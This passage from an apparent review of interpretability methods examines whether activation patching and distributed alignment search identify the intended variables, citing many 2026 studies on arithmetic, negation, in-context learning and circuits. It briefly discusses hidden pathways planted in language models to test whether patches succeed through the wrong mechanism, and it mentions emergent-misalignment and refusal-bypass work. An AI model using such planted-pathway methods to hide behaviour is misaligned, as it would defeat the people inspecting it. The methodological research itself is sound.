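*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) gives better evidence that the shape of the natural set matters. It studies questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. The average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop. When the researchers moved an activation along a curve fitted to this loop, probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, across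 the inside of the loop, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and at times an unrelated token became more likely than any day.

### Natural-looking patches with the wrong mechanism

Staying near natural activations does not show that a patch changed the right variable. In the AND network, copying the whole activation for (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives a natural state and the answer "true". Transferring only p would do the same, because q is 1 in both runs. The distance from natural activations is zero whether the patch is described as copying the whole activation or as transferring only p.

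In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can at least reveal hidden pathways. They planted extra pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds just high enough that no benchmark prompt activated them, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. After each successful patch, they switched the planted pathways off. If the answer changed back, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

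They then tested how well distance from natural activations at the patched site identifies these cases. The score is the probability that a wrong-mechanism success lies farther from natural activations than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On sentences such as "The king from Paris said that", which should continue with "he" or "she", two standard distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to look *more* natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one. On subject–verb agreement, the same distances never scored above 0.62.

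Training can favour pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual range. When DAS was trained on the pronoun task with such pathways planted, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them. On the agreement task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most about 7%. The planted pathways were designed to be easy to exploit, so these results show how DAS behaves when a shortcut exists, but not how common such shortcuts are.

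In GPT-2, Liu and Chen also tried penalizing unnatural activity in the layers *after* the patch. On the pronoun task, this lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, but cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. When they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, the penalty was much less effective, and at least 92% of the remaining successes still came through planted pathways.

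### Unnatural patches with a sound explanation

An unnatural state does not refute an explanation either, since patching even the "faithful" unit of the three-unit network produced one. Some experiments need unnatural states. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching two sites together can separate hypotheses that agree on every state single-site patches reach.

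Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models suggest that much of the divergence is harmless. They held later MLP neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much this reduced the model's margin in favor of that answer. For whole-state patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions lost more than a typical margin in natural runs. Distance at the patched site was only weakly related to this loss.

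Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When the researchers barred DAS from the main direction of variation and from the direction it had originally found, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement depended on neurons outside their natural range. Qwen2.5-7B has no planted pathway to switch off, so Liu and Chen can only call these successes candidates for a wrong mechanism. The low rates elsewhere are not conclusive either, because the test can miss wrong mechanisms. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

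## Tests of which variable a subspace carries

A patch can have an effect of the right size, keep the network within its ordinary range, and still transfer something that is only correlated with the intended variable. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* gives an example from arithmetic verification, the task of judging whether a stated result is correct. In three instruction-tuned language models, DAS found a subspace for "arithmetic truth" that could steer incorrect predictions towards correct ones. By the usual standard, this subspace encodes whether the arithmetic is true.

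On held-out cases, however, a probe trained to read the truth performed at chance, while a probe trained to read the model's own prediction was always right. The study concludes that the subspace encodes a bias towards one prediction.

### Truth and prediction

Suppose the model wrongly rejects the base sum "17 + 25 = 42", and the source is a true sum that it accepts. Patching would correct the answer whether the subspace carries the sum's truth or the model's prediction, so a successful patch doesn't favor either explanation. A true sum that the model wrongly rejects is a better source. The patched model should accept the base sum if the subspace carries truth and reject it if the subspace carries the prediction. Truth and prediction match on every input that the model gets right, so pairs made only from such inputs can't distinguish them.

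The chance result also suggests that the model's predictions on the held-out cases were right only about half the time. If the model had been right on 80% of them, a probe could have scored about 80% for truth just by reading the prediction. Accuracy of about half is best for this test, because the prediction then gives no information about the truth.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, corrected the models' mistakes. According to the study, it did so by bypassing the subspace. The subspace therefore controls the models' direct answers, but they can answer correctly without it.

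The entailment subspace that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT held the two words from which later layers could compute the relation, whereas the arithmetic subspace holds the answer the model has already computed. Patching can therefore succeed on a subspace that carries a variable's causes or consequences instead of the variable itself.

### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

The most direct remedy is to choose pairs for which the rival variables predict different outputs. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) does this for negation. Its models are given an assumption and a claim, and classify the claim as true, false or unknown. If the assumption is "Ann did not visit Rome", the claim "Ann visited Rome" is false and "Ann visited Oslo" is unknown. The hypothesis is that a model checks whether both sentences describe the same event, and then whether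 they have the same polarity, meaning both affirm the event or both deny it.

A subspace that changes the answer might carry the claim's polarity, the assumption's polarity, whether the two agree, or simply the source's answer. Take a base in which both sentences affirm the same event, so that the answer is "true". The four candidates then predict these answers after a patch:

| Source | Claim's polarity | Assumption's polarity | Agreement | Source's answer |
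|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim negated | False | True | False | False |
| Only the assumption negated | True | False | False | False |
| Both negated | False | False | True | True |
| Only the assumption negated, different events | True | False | False | Unknown |

Doan and colleagues train a 64-dimensional subspace for each variable, freeze it, and test it on controls of this kind. They report each subspace's lowest IIA across the controls, since an average could hide a control on which it fails outright. For the claim's polarity, the lowest IIA was 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini Instruct and 88.1% in Qwen3-8B. For the assumption's polarity, it was 68.3% and 70.2%, respectively. A subspace that carried only one of the rival variables would score near zero on at least one control, so these results are good evidence that neither variable's subspace carries just a single rival.

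Agreement is harder to identify because, when the events match, it predicts the same answer as copying the source's answer in every row. The two predictions differ only for a source with different events, whose answer is "unknown" even though its polarities still agree or disagree. Doan and colleagues test this case separately and find that transfer depends on whether the events match. The evidence for a representation of agreement itself, independent of the answer, is therefore weaker than the evidence for the two polarities. Doan and colleagues claim only to distinguish between the candidates they list, not to have found a unique variable.

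### New wordings and new datasets

Another test is to train the subspace on one kind of input and patch it on another. If it carries the intended variable, it should still work when the wording changes. Doan and colleagues trained subspaces on sentences with "did not". These subspaces also worked for other forms of negation, but only partially on examples from MNLI, a widely used collection of inference problems.

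A signal that looks general within one dataset may still be specific to that dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how eleven models represent whether an answer to a question is factually correct. They used DAS to localize the causal effect to at most five dimensions, but probes trained on one question-answering dataset performed near chance on others. Their AUC (the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one) ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several datasets raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

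The models therefore have a signal for correctness that several datasets share, but one dataset was not enough to isolate it. The transfer result concerns probes rather than the DAS subspace, and Cho and colleagues leave open what each of the subspace's five dimensions encodes.

A transfer test can separate two correlated variables only if the new inputs break the correlation between them. Truth and the model's prediction stay correlated in any template on which the model is usually right, so a subspace that carries the prediction would transfer between such templates.

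### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

A patch should also leave other variables alone. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this with facts about entities such as cities. A model's activation at a city's name may hold its country, continent, language and time zone together. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe the two scores that a patch must do well on:

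- **Cause** measures whether the patch carries the source's value of the target attribute into the output.
- **Isolation** measures whether the model's answers about other attributes stay as they were.

Suppose the base is Toronto, the source is Madrid and the target is language. After the patch, the model should say that people in Toronto speak Spanish (the cause test) but still place Toronto in North America (the isolation test). Copying the whole activation would pass the cause test and fail the isolation test, so Tanyel and Ayvaz expect whole-state patching to fail on such pairs. A patch with no effect would fail the cause test and pass the isolation test. The results are therefore informative only together. Passing both tests rules out a subspace that carries the city's identity, but not one that carries a variable that accompanies the target and is missing from the benchmark.

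Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the researcher knows every intermediate value. In 47 + 25 = 72, the units column passes a carry of 1 to the tens column. If a patch changes only that carry to 0, the answer should become 62. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for such a carry variable in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all post-training. Dalton chose pairs in which the new carry should change only one digit, and counted a patch as successful only if the complete answer matched the prediction.

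Linear probes at the end of the prompt recovered the incoming carry with 71% accuracy in the earlier checkpoint and 74% in the later one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But Boundless DAS gave the predicted answer on only one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) in the earlier checkpoint and eight (12.5%) in the later one, and it did not consistently preserve the other digits. Moving activations along the probe's direction made the predicted answer no more likely than moving them equally far in random directions.

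A low score on held-out pairs could mean that the subspace fitted only its training problems or that the search never found a working one. Dalton also copied whole layer 27 activations at the eight tokens before the calculation for the target column. None of 64 pairs gave the predicted answer, so a poor choice of subspace does not explain the failure at that site. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over several places or encoded non-linearly, but adds that the intervention sites, the optimisation or the assumed carry variable could also be at fault.

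### Testing every pair of inputs

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret because a score of, say, 78% could come from a patch that is slightly unreliable on every input or from one that works perfectly on some inputs and fails on others. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases by testing all pairs of inputs within a sample. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if patching in either direction gives the output that the high-level model predicts. They then search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are consistent, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

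Their simplest example is a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned to compute (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. A search for a subspace that carries the final answer found an early site with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs there fell into two groups, depending on whether A ∧ B was true. When A ∧ B is false, the answer is just C, so a subspace that carries only C can be mistaken for one that carries the answer.

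A calculation supports this reading. A patch that transfers only C would give the predicted output whenever C is true in the source, which happens in half of all pairs. When C is false in the source, the patch would still succeed if A ∧ B has the same value in both inputs, which happens with probability 10/16. The expected IIA is therefore ½ + ½ × 10/16, or about 81%, close to the measured value. Li and colleagues then added A ∧ B to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure to find its parts.

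High scores within a group can be misleading, though. When A ∧ B is true, every answer is "true", so a patch with no effect would also score 100%. The same problem affects their analysis of RAVEL. They trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B to transfer a city's language and leave its other attributes unchanged, but its held-out IIA was only 14.3%. About 10% of pairs were consistent, mostly within a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities. IIA within these groups was around 98%.

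Li and colleagues infer that the subspace separates a few major languages without capturing language in general. But two cities in the same group have the same language, so the correct patch between them changes nothing. The result therefore fits equally well with a subspace that hardly transfers language. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to score only the pairs for which the high-level model predicts a change.

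A third example largely avoids this problem. Each prompt gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position. Patches of the whole activation at layer 15 were consistent for 24% of pairs, and the well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last. Swapping positions within that group usually changes the predicted answer, so its high IIA is evidence for the hypothesis on those inputs.

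Li and colleagues first discard the inputs that the model answers incorrectly, so that the model's mistakes do not count against the explanation. This is sensible for their purpose, but it also removes every input on which the correct answer and the model's prediction differ, so the method would not have exposed the arithmetic subspace.

### How little a random subspace should do

Many studies compare a learned subspace with a random one of the same dimension. The first-order theory gives the result to expect. The mean effect of a patch is tr(PᵀMP), which equals tr(MPPᵀ), and whole-state patching has the effect tr M. If we average PPᵀ over all k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space, the result cannot favour any direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The trace of PPᵀ is always k, so this average is k/D times the identity, and the expected effect of a random subspace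 is

(k/D) tr M.

A random subspace with 73 of 4,096 dimensions has, on average, 1.8% of the whole-state effect. Individual draws stay close to this average. If all pairs share one readout direction, at 80 degrees to the mean change in the activation, the standard deviation between draws is about 1.2% of the whole-state effect. A subspace with a tenth of the whole-state effect would therefore have a larger effect than nearly every random subspace of its size. A subspace that carried the wrong variable would too, as long as that variable affected the output.

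*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in an experiment that removes a subspace during fine-tuning instead of patching it. The random control subspace has the same dimension k and is removed at the same layers, but it captures only about k/D of the activation's squared length, where D = 5,120. The learned subspace captures much more. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the effect depends on the particular direction removed or would follow from removing any direction that the model uses a lot. A random subspace matched for its share of the activation would separate these explanations, but the paper does not include that control. It also uses only one random draw.

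*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) credits a DAS subspace only with the amount by which its score exceeds those of two controls, a random subspace and a "leakage baseline". The controls are meant to measure what a patch achieves without the proposed mechanism. This is more cautious than reporting the raw score, but patching a small random subspace should have almost no effect, so most of any correction must come from the leakage baseline.

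### What the complement adds

Researchers also often patch the complement, the part of the activation perpendicular to the learned subspace, and take a small effect as further evidence for the subspace. To first order, the effects of patching the subspace and the complement add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. If a study has already patched the subspace and the whole activation, patching the complement mainly shows how far the network departs from linearity.

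Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both controls in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. In a corrupted version of the prompt, the examples no longer followed a consistent relation. They then patched activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one at layer 30.

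| Patched from the clean run | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The chosen 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0.0% |

The clean prompt itself gave 66.0%. Restoring most of the lost accuracy with 1.8% of the dimensions is a real finding. The last row is not a second, independent finding, because the two rows above it already imply that the complement can contribute little. If accuracies added up, the complement would restore 19.3% of the loss, or five percentage points. It restored nothing, perhaps because a shift in the odds too small to change any answer by itself can still change some when added to the shift from the 73 dimensions. Logit differences would show whether the complement has any effect.

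In a further test, Tang and colleagues tried to make the model follow a different relation. It did so in 58.8% of cases when they patched the learned subspace, 2.3% when they patched a random subspace of the same size, and 2.5% without a patch. The random result is unsurprising, because patching a random subspace of that size is expected to produce only 1.8% of the effect of patching the whole state. When they patched a subspace estimated from an unrelated task, the model followed the different relation in 3.3% of cases. This is a better control, because the activations probably vary more along that subspace's directions than along random ones.

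These controls support Tang and colleagues' argument that the effect does not come merely from the size of the intervention, but they do not show that the 73 dimensions carry the relation. The researchers chose the dimensions by how strongly activations varied with the target labels, at a layer close to the output. In the main experiment, the clean and corrupted prompts also ended with the same query. A subspace that carried only the answer, such as "Tokyo", would therefore restore accuracy just as well as one that carried the relation "capital of".

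A source prompt that differs from the base prompt in both country and relation would show whether the subspace carries the relation or the answer. Suppose the source prompt asks for the capital of France and the base prompt asks for the language of Japan. The patched model should answer "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the relation and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

### Subspaces chosen without labels

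The choice of subspace matters less if it does not depend on labels or on the output after a patch. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, using TabPFN 2.5, a transformer that predicts a column of a table from example rows. They used principal component analysis to order the 192 directions of the residual stream by how much the activations varied along them, and chose the first 64. They ran the model on one set of example rows, patched in the activations along those 64 directions from a run with another set, and measured how far the predictions moved towards those of the second run.

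Over eight pairs of real datasets, these 64 directions carried 85% to 95% of the effect of patching all 192 at block 12 of 24, except for one pair with 59%. The 64 directions with the least variation carried at most 2%. Random sets of 64 carried 6% to 35%. Here a random subspace contains a third of all dimensions, so the control is much more demanding than in Llama. (The comparison with k/D is only rough, because the study measures effects by squared error.)

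Sharma and colleagues argue that this choice guards against illusory effects because it cannot favour a subspace for its effect on the output. Theory supports them. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that patching a subspace that contains every difference between base and source activations is exactly the same as patching the whole state. Patching a subspace with most of the variation should come close. They also calculate that, in a 2,048-dimensional space with an angle of 80 degrees between change and readout, confining a trained direction to a small subspace lowers its maximum effect from 3.38 times the whole-state effect to about 1.03 times. The small subspace in this calculation has eight dimensions and contains the direction of change and seven random directions.

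A patch that behaves like whole-state patching is nearly as unselective. The top 64 directions transfer whatever varies most between the two runs, which may include several variables at once. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their result on real data as locating the channel through which the example rows influence predictions, not as identifying a particular quantity in it. For example, in their one control pair, they made the second set of targets by shuffling the first across rows, which breaks the link between the inputs and the values to predict, but the top 64 directions still carried 93% of the effect.

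## What the choice of interventions and assumptions can settle

Well-chosen inputs can distinguish between two variables that a subspace might carry. But some rival explanations predict the same results for every ordinary input and every patch to a single site, and differ only when two sites change at once. Suppose that replacing one head's output raises the logit difference by 0.5. Using this number to describe a larger circuit assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head had also changed. Kadu and colleagues show that patching one site at a time generally cannot test this assumption, and they work out which explanations such patching cannot rule out.

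### The states that an experiment reaches

Suppose a model has two sites, A and B, where B takes A's output as input, and one number describes each output, a for A and b for B. In the unpatched run these numbers are a₀ and b₀. A hypothesis is a function that predicts the readout, such as the logit difference, from a and b. The states an experiment reaches are the pairs (a, b) its patches produce. If two hypotheses predict the same readout at all of these states, the experiment cannot distinguish them.

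Suppose that B depends on A linearly, so that b = ma + c. If we patch A and let the network continue, B recomputes and the state stays on the line b = ma + c. If we patch B, A keeps its original value and the state stays on the line a = a₀. Single-site patches reach only these two lines. The product

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both, because one factor vanishes on each line. We can therefore add any multiple of it to a hypothesis without changing what the hypothesis predicts for single-site patches. Away from the lines the product is an interaction, because it makes the effect of B depend on A.

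For example, let both sites be 0 in the unpatched run and let b = a. Two hypotheses then make these predictions:

| Intervention | State (a, b) | a + b | a + b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A to 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B to 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 2 and hold B at 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Patch A to 2 and B to 3 | (2, 3) | 5 | 7 |

Changing B from 0 to 3 adds 3 under both hypotheses if A is left unchanged. If A is set to 2, the same change adds 3 under the first hypothesis and 9 under the second.

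Kadu and colleagues count how many dimensions single-site patching leaves undetermined if the hypotheses are polynomials of degree three or less. With two sites, such a polynomial has ten coefficients. Patching one site at a time varies the input along one line per site, and on each line the polynomial is a cubic in one variable with four coefficients. The two lines cross at the unpatched state, where the cubics must agree, so patching fixes 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 dimensions and leaves three (30.0%) undetermined. With five sites there are 56 coefficients, and the five lines fix 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 dimensions, leaving 40 (71.4%) undetermined. Joint patching, which sets several sites at once, can determine every such polynomial if it covers all combinations of four values per site, but with five sites that means 1,024 combinations.

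Clamping, which means holding B at its original value while patching A, reaches different states than ordinary single-site patching and misses a different interaction, (a − a₀)(b − b₀). Combining the two methods leaves only one of the ten dimensions undetermined.

The percentages assume linear connections. If A reaches B through an idealised normalisation step, the simplest hidden polynomial has degree five, and if it does so through an idealised softmax or gate, no polynomial can be hidden. These theorems describe each site by a single number, so they do not show that real transformers contain hidden interactions. The researchers replace whole outputs, but the argument applies to any two values that an experimenter can set separately, including those of two subspaces.

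### Joint patches in trained models

Kadu and colleagues then recorded activations in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks. Each run used a pair of attention-layer outputs, and they summarised each output by its component along the direction that separates the two candidate answers. In these models the recomputed values of b scatter around a line, so single-site patching can in principle distinguish all the cubics. In practice it may distinguish them only weakly, because the interaction term is small at all the points that single-site patches reach.

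In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of this term was more than ten times larger over jointly patched states than over single-site states. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher than for 95% of 200 random polynomials from the same run. If such an interaction exists, joint patching would therefore give much better evidence of it. The comparison cannot show that the interaction exists, because it uses only the internal states. The readout was used only to exclude runs in which it barely varied.

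The researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the runs, and many of the runs share prompts. When they grouped the runs by model, task and prompt, every run passed the tenfold mark in 28 of 38 groups. They also found that the comparison is easy to distort. Their single-site patches went beyond the source run's values, but their first joint patches did not. In 105 runs, this difference made single-site patching look better at detecting some other term. The number fell to nine when they gave both kinds of patch the same range.

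### Whether a head's effect carries over

To measure an interaction directly, one can run the two missing combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A has output u and B has output v, and write 0 for an output left at its original value. The change in B's effect when A changes is

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

In the example above, this is 0 for the first hypothesis and 7 + 2 − 3 + 0 = 6 for the second.

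Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the name task in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover head as B. Twelve pairs of heads on three prompts gave 31 usable runs, each with 256 joint states. Changing the S-Inhibition head's output shifted the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual size in the median run (root mean square over the joint states). Single states could deviate more, and the largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4% across runs. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the changes met both criteria for being small in all eight sentence templates.

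This is good evidence that the two heads' outputs contribute almost additively to the logit difference. But the test fixes the Name Mover's output, so it provides no evidence about the main step of the circuit, in which S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Movers attend and therefore what they write. The test can only detect interactions in later layers and the final normalisation, where a small interaction is less surprising.

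The replication also included early heads with no known role in the task, but most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise for a comparison. The preregistered rule required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory. Fitting a curve to the single-site data could not have replaced the extra runs, because a cubic fit predicted the interaction with a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero had an error of 0.010.

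*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about the same circuit. It shows that patching's estimate of a component's indirect effect also includes interactions with the states of other components. Patching can therefore miss components that matter only when others are in certain states, or make them look more important than they are. This is compatible with Kadu and colleagues' finding, because they held fixed the output through which much of this dependence would pass.

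### Restoring a behaviour and removing it

The direction of a patch also affects what it tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The reverse patch tests whether the activations it replaces are necessary to maintain the behaviour. In their example, a head passes on the word "Nobel" and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output restores the behaviour, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head, the neuron or the words breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds more of the circuit in this case.

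With redundant components, it finds less. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a network whose score is a sum of contributions from several "carriers", such as heads or MLPs. The sign of the score decides the answer. The smallest version of the paper's construction has two carriers:

| Run | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
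| Base | −½ | −½ | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Base, with carrier 1 from the source | 1 | −½ | ½ |
| Base, with carrier 1 removed | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| Source, with carrier 1 from the base | −½ | 1 | ½ |

Patching either carrier into the base run changes the answer, so each is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because the answer stays the same when either one is removed from the base run or replaced in the source run.

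Khemais proves that patching and removal measure different things. Patching changes the score by the difference between the carrier's contributions in the two runs, here 1½, while removal changes it by the carrier's own contribution in the base run, here ½. Neither change bounds the other. The two directions of patching both shift the score by 1½, and they affect the answer differently only because the source run's score starts further from zero. Reporting scores instead of answers therefore resolves the conflict between the two patching directions, but not the difference between patching and removal.

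A small trained transformer showed the same pattern. It had to look up the value for a key, and a marker indicated whether the prompt displayed the key itself or a coded version. Patching the output of the first MLP layer changed 85% of answers, with a median effect of 104% of the source run's. Removing the corresponding directions from the layer's weights still left 57% of answers correct. Khemais presents this as a sign of redundancy, but the search had found only one sufficient site in this network. Patching and removal also measure different things, which could explain the result without a second carrier.

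Redundancy can also appear only after components are knocked out. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suggest that the model learned this from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

When patching works in several subspaces, the network may therefore use all of them. If the two carriers in the table occupy perpendicular subspaces of one activation, patching either gives the predicted answer on this pair, so both have a perfect IIA. Both also contribute to the score in unpatched runs, which a dormant direction does not. Patching either one alone moves the score by 1½, half the difference between the base and source runs, and patching both moves it the full 3. In the three-unit network, by contrast, patching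 the mixed direction and the third unit together gave 9, overshooting the source's output of 5. Finding a second working subspace is thus a reason to patch both together. It refutes the claim that the first subspace is the only one, but not the claim that the network uses the first.

### What published papers say about their assumptions

No set of patches removes the need for assumptions, so it matters whether papers state them. Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and a single coder answered four questions about each.

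| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 by implication |
| Does the text state the assumptions that identify the cause? | 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Does it offer a validation score in place of such assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The original DAS paper received a rating of "in part" on the last three questions. The two papers that clearly separated validation from identification, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were both critiques of existing methods.

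In the wider check of thirty papers, 19 to 26 offered a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the two coders. The coders' agreement beyond chance was moderate on this question (κ = 0.43) and weak on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26). Because they read only titles and abstracts, the range is better evidence of how papers present their findings than of what the papers contain.

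Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. For a DAS result, one assumption would be that the search found a genuine alignment rather than an artefact of optimisation. For name position, authors might also list the assumption that no rival variable changes along with it in their pairs, and name the pairs that would reveal such a variable. Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should look for assumptions with real content and for results that would count against those assumptions.

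### Matching each claim to its evidence

Joshi and colleagues approach the same gap from the wording of claims. They use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, in which evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Observational** evidence shows that certain activations predict refusal. It supports the claim that one can read refusal from this layer.
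- **Interventional** evidence shows that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. It supports a claim about control on the tested prompts, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work on new attacks.
- **Counterfactual** evidence concerns a single case, such as whether a particular prompt that got past the model's defences would have met with refusal if the activations had been different.

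They class DAS as interventional and the word "encodes" as counterfactual, so the statement "DAS shows that this subspace encodes name position" is stronger than the evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% of the claims they could score can be read as stronger than the method supports. The figure fell to 47.0% when they did not count a claim as overstated if the only problem was a conventional verb or the word "the", as in "the circuit".

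Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 made the first annotations, and seven models repeated the classifications with moderate agreement. The fact-check against the original papers covered 43 claims. The rules also assign "encodes" to the top level even if an author means only that a probe can decode the variable. Joshi and colleagues therefore present the figures as a measure of possible misreading, not of unreliable findings.

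At the top level, neural networks differ from medical patients. Nobody can treat the same patient twice, so what would have happened to that patient under another treatment is unobservable. A network can run again on the same input, and without random sampling it gives the same result, so a patch does reveal what this input would have produced under this intervention. It is harder to specify which intervention a claim is about. Whether "the model would have failed without this head" is true depends on whether one sets the head's output to zero or to its value on another input, and on whether the backup heads may respond. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that a claim of necessity requires a model of what stays fixed.

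### What causal representation learning can identify

For claims about encoding, Joshi and colleagues turn to causal representation learning. Researchers in this field assume that hidden variables produce the data through an unknown function, and study when those variables can be recovered from the data alone. Without further structure they can't be, because any invertible remixing of the recovered variables fits the data just as well. Three kinds of structure can narrow the possibilities: data from before and after interventions, natural variation across times or contexts, and restrictions on the variables or the function, such as independence or sparsity. Limiting an alignment map to linear functions is a restriction of the third kind. With enough structure, the variables are identifiable up to their order and scale.

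Sparse shift autoencoders, which Shruti Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the differences are diverse enough, the method provably recovers each concept that varies, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it cannot separate them. DAS has the same limit, but for sparse shift autoencoders we know in advance from a theorem what the data must contain.

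How much needs to be identified depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing a single fact requires individual variables, while steering may need only the subspace that a group of related concepts shares. Whether the assumptions hold for a given language model is an empirical question. Even perfect recovery would only establish what the activations contain, and interventions would still be needed to show that the network uses it.

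### Certificates for a measured score

An IIA is also an estimate from a finite number of patches. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as the average of a score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and calculates how far the measured average can be from the true one. For n independent tests fixed in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) says that with 95% confidence the error is at most

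√(ln 40 / 2n).

With 1,000 pairs, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The bound doesn't hold if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, so Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version widens the margin for 1,000 pairs to 9.5 points, but one that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. Researchers can also search for failures with this method, as long as the average gives the extra failures proportionally less weight. A researcher who picks the best of many subspaces must correct for that selection.

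The certificate applies only to the stated distributions. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and simplified it by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then swapped each remaining unit's activation between two images with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.1, the best simplified network agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests. At 0.5, it agreed on 68.9%, and none of the twelve simplified networks reached 90%.

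On the name task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee certified five circuits with 3 to 13 heads. Each restored more than 95% of the lost logit difference on average, with 95% confidence. The score caps recovery at 100%, so it would not reveal a patch that overshoots. Because all five circuits passed the same test, passing it cannot show which of them describes the mechanism. Asiaee says that the method solves the problem of estimation, not identification.
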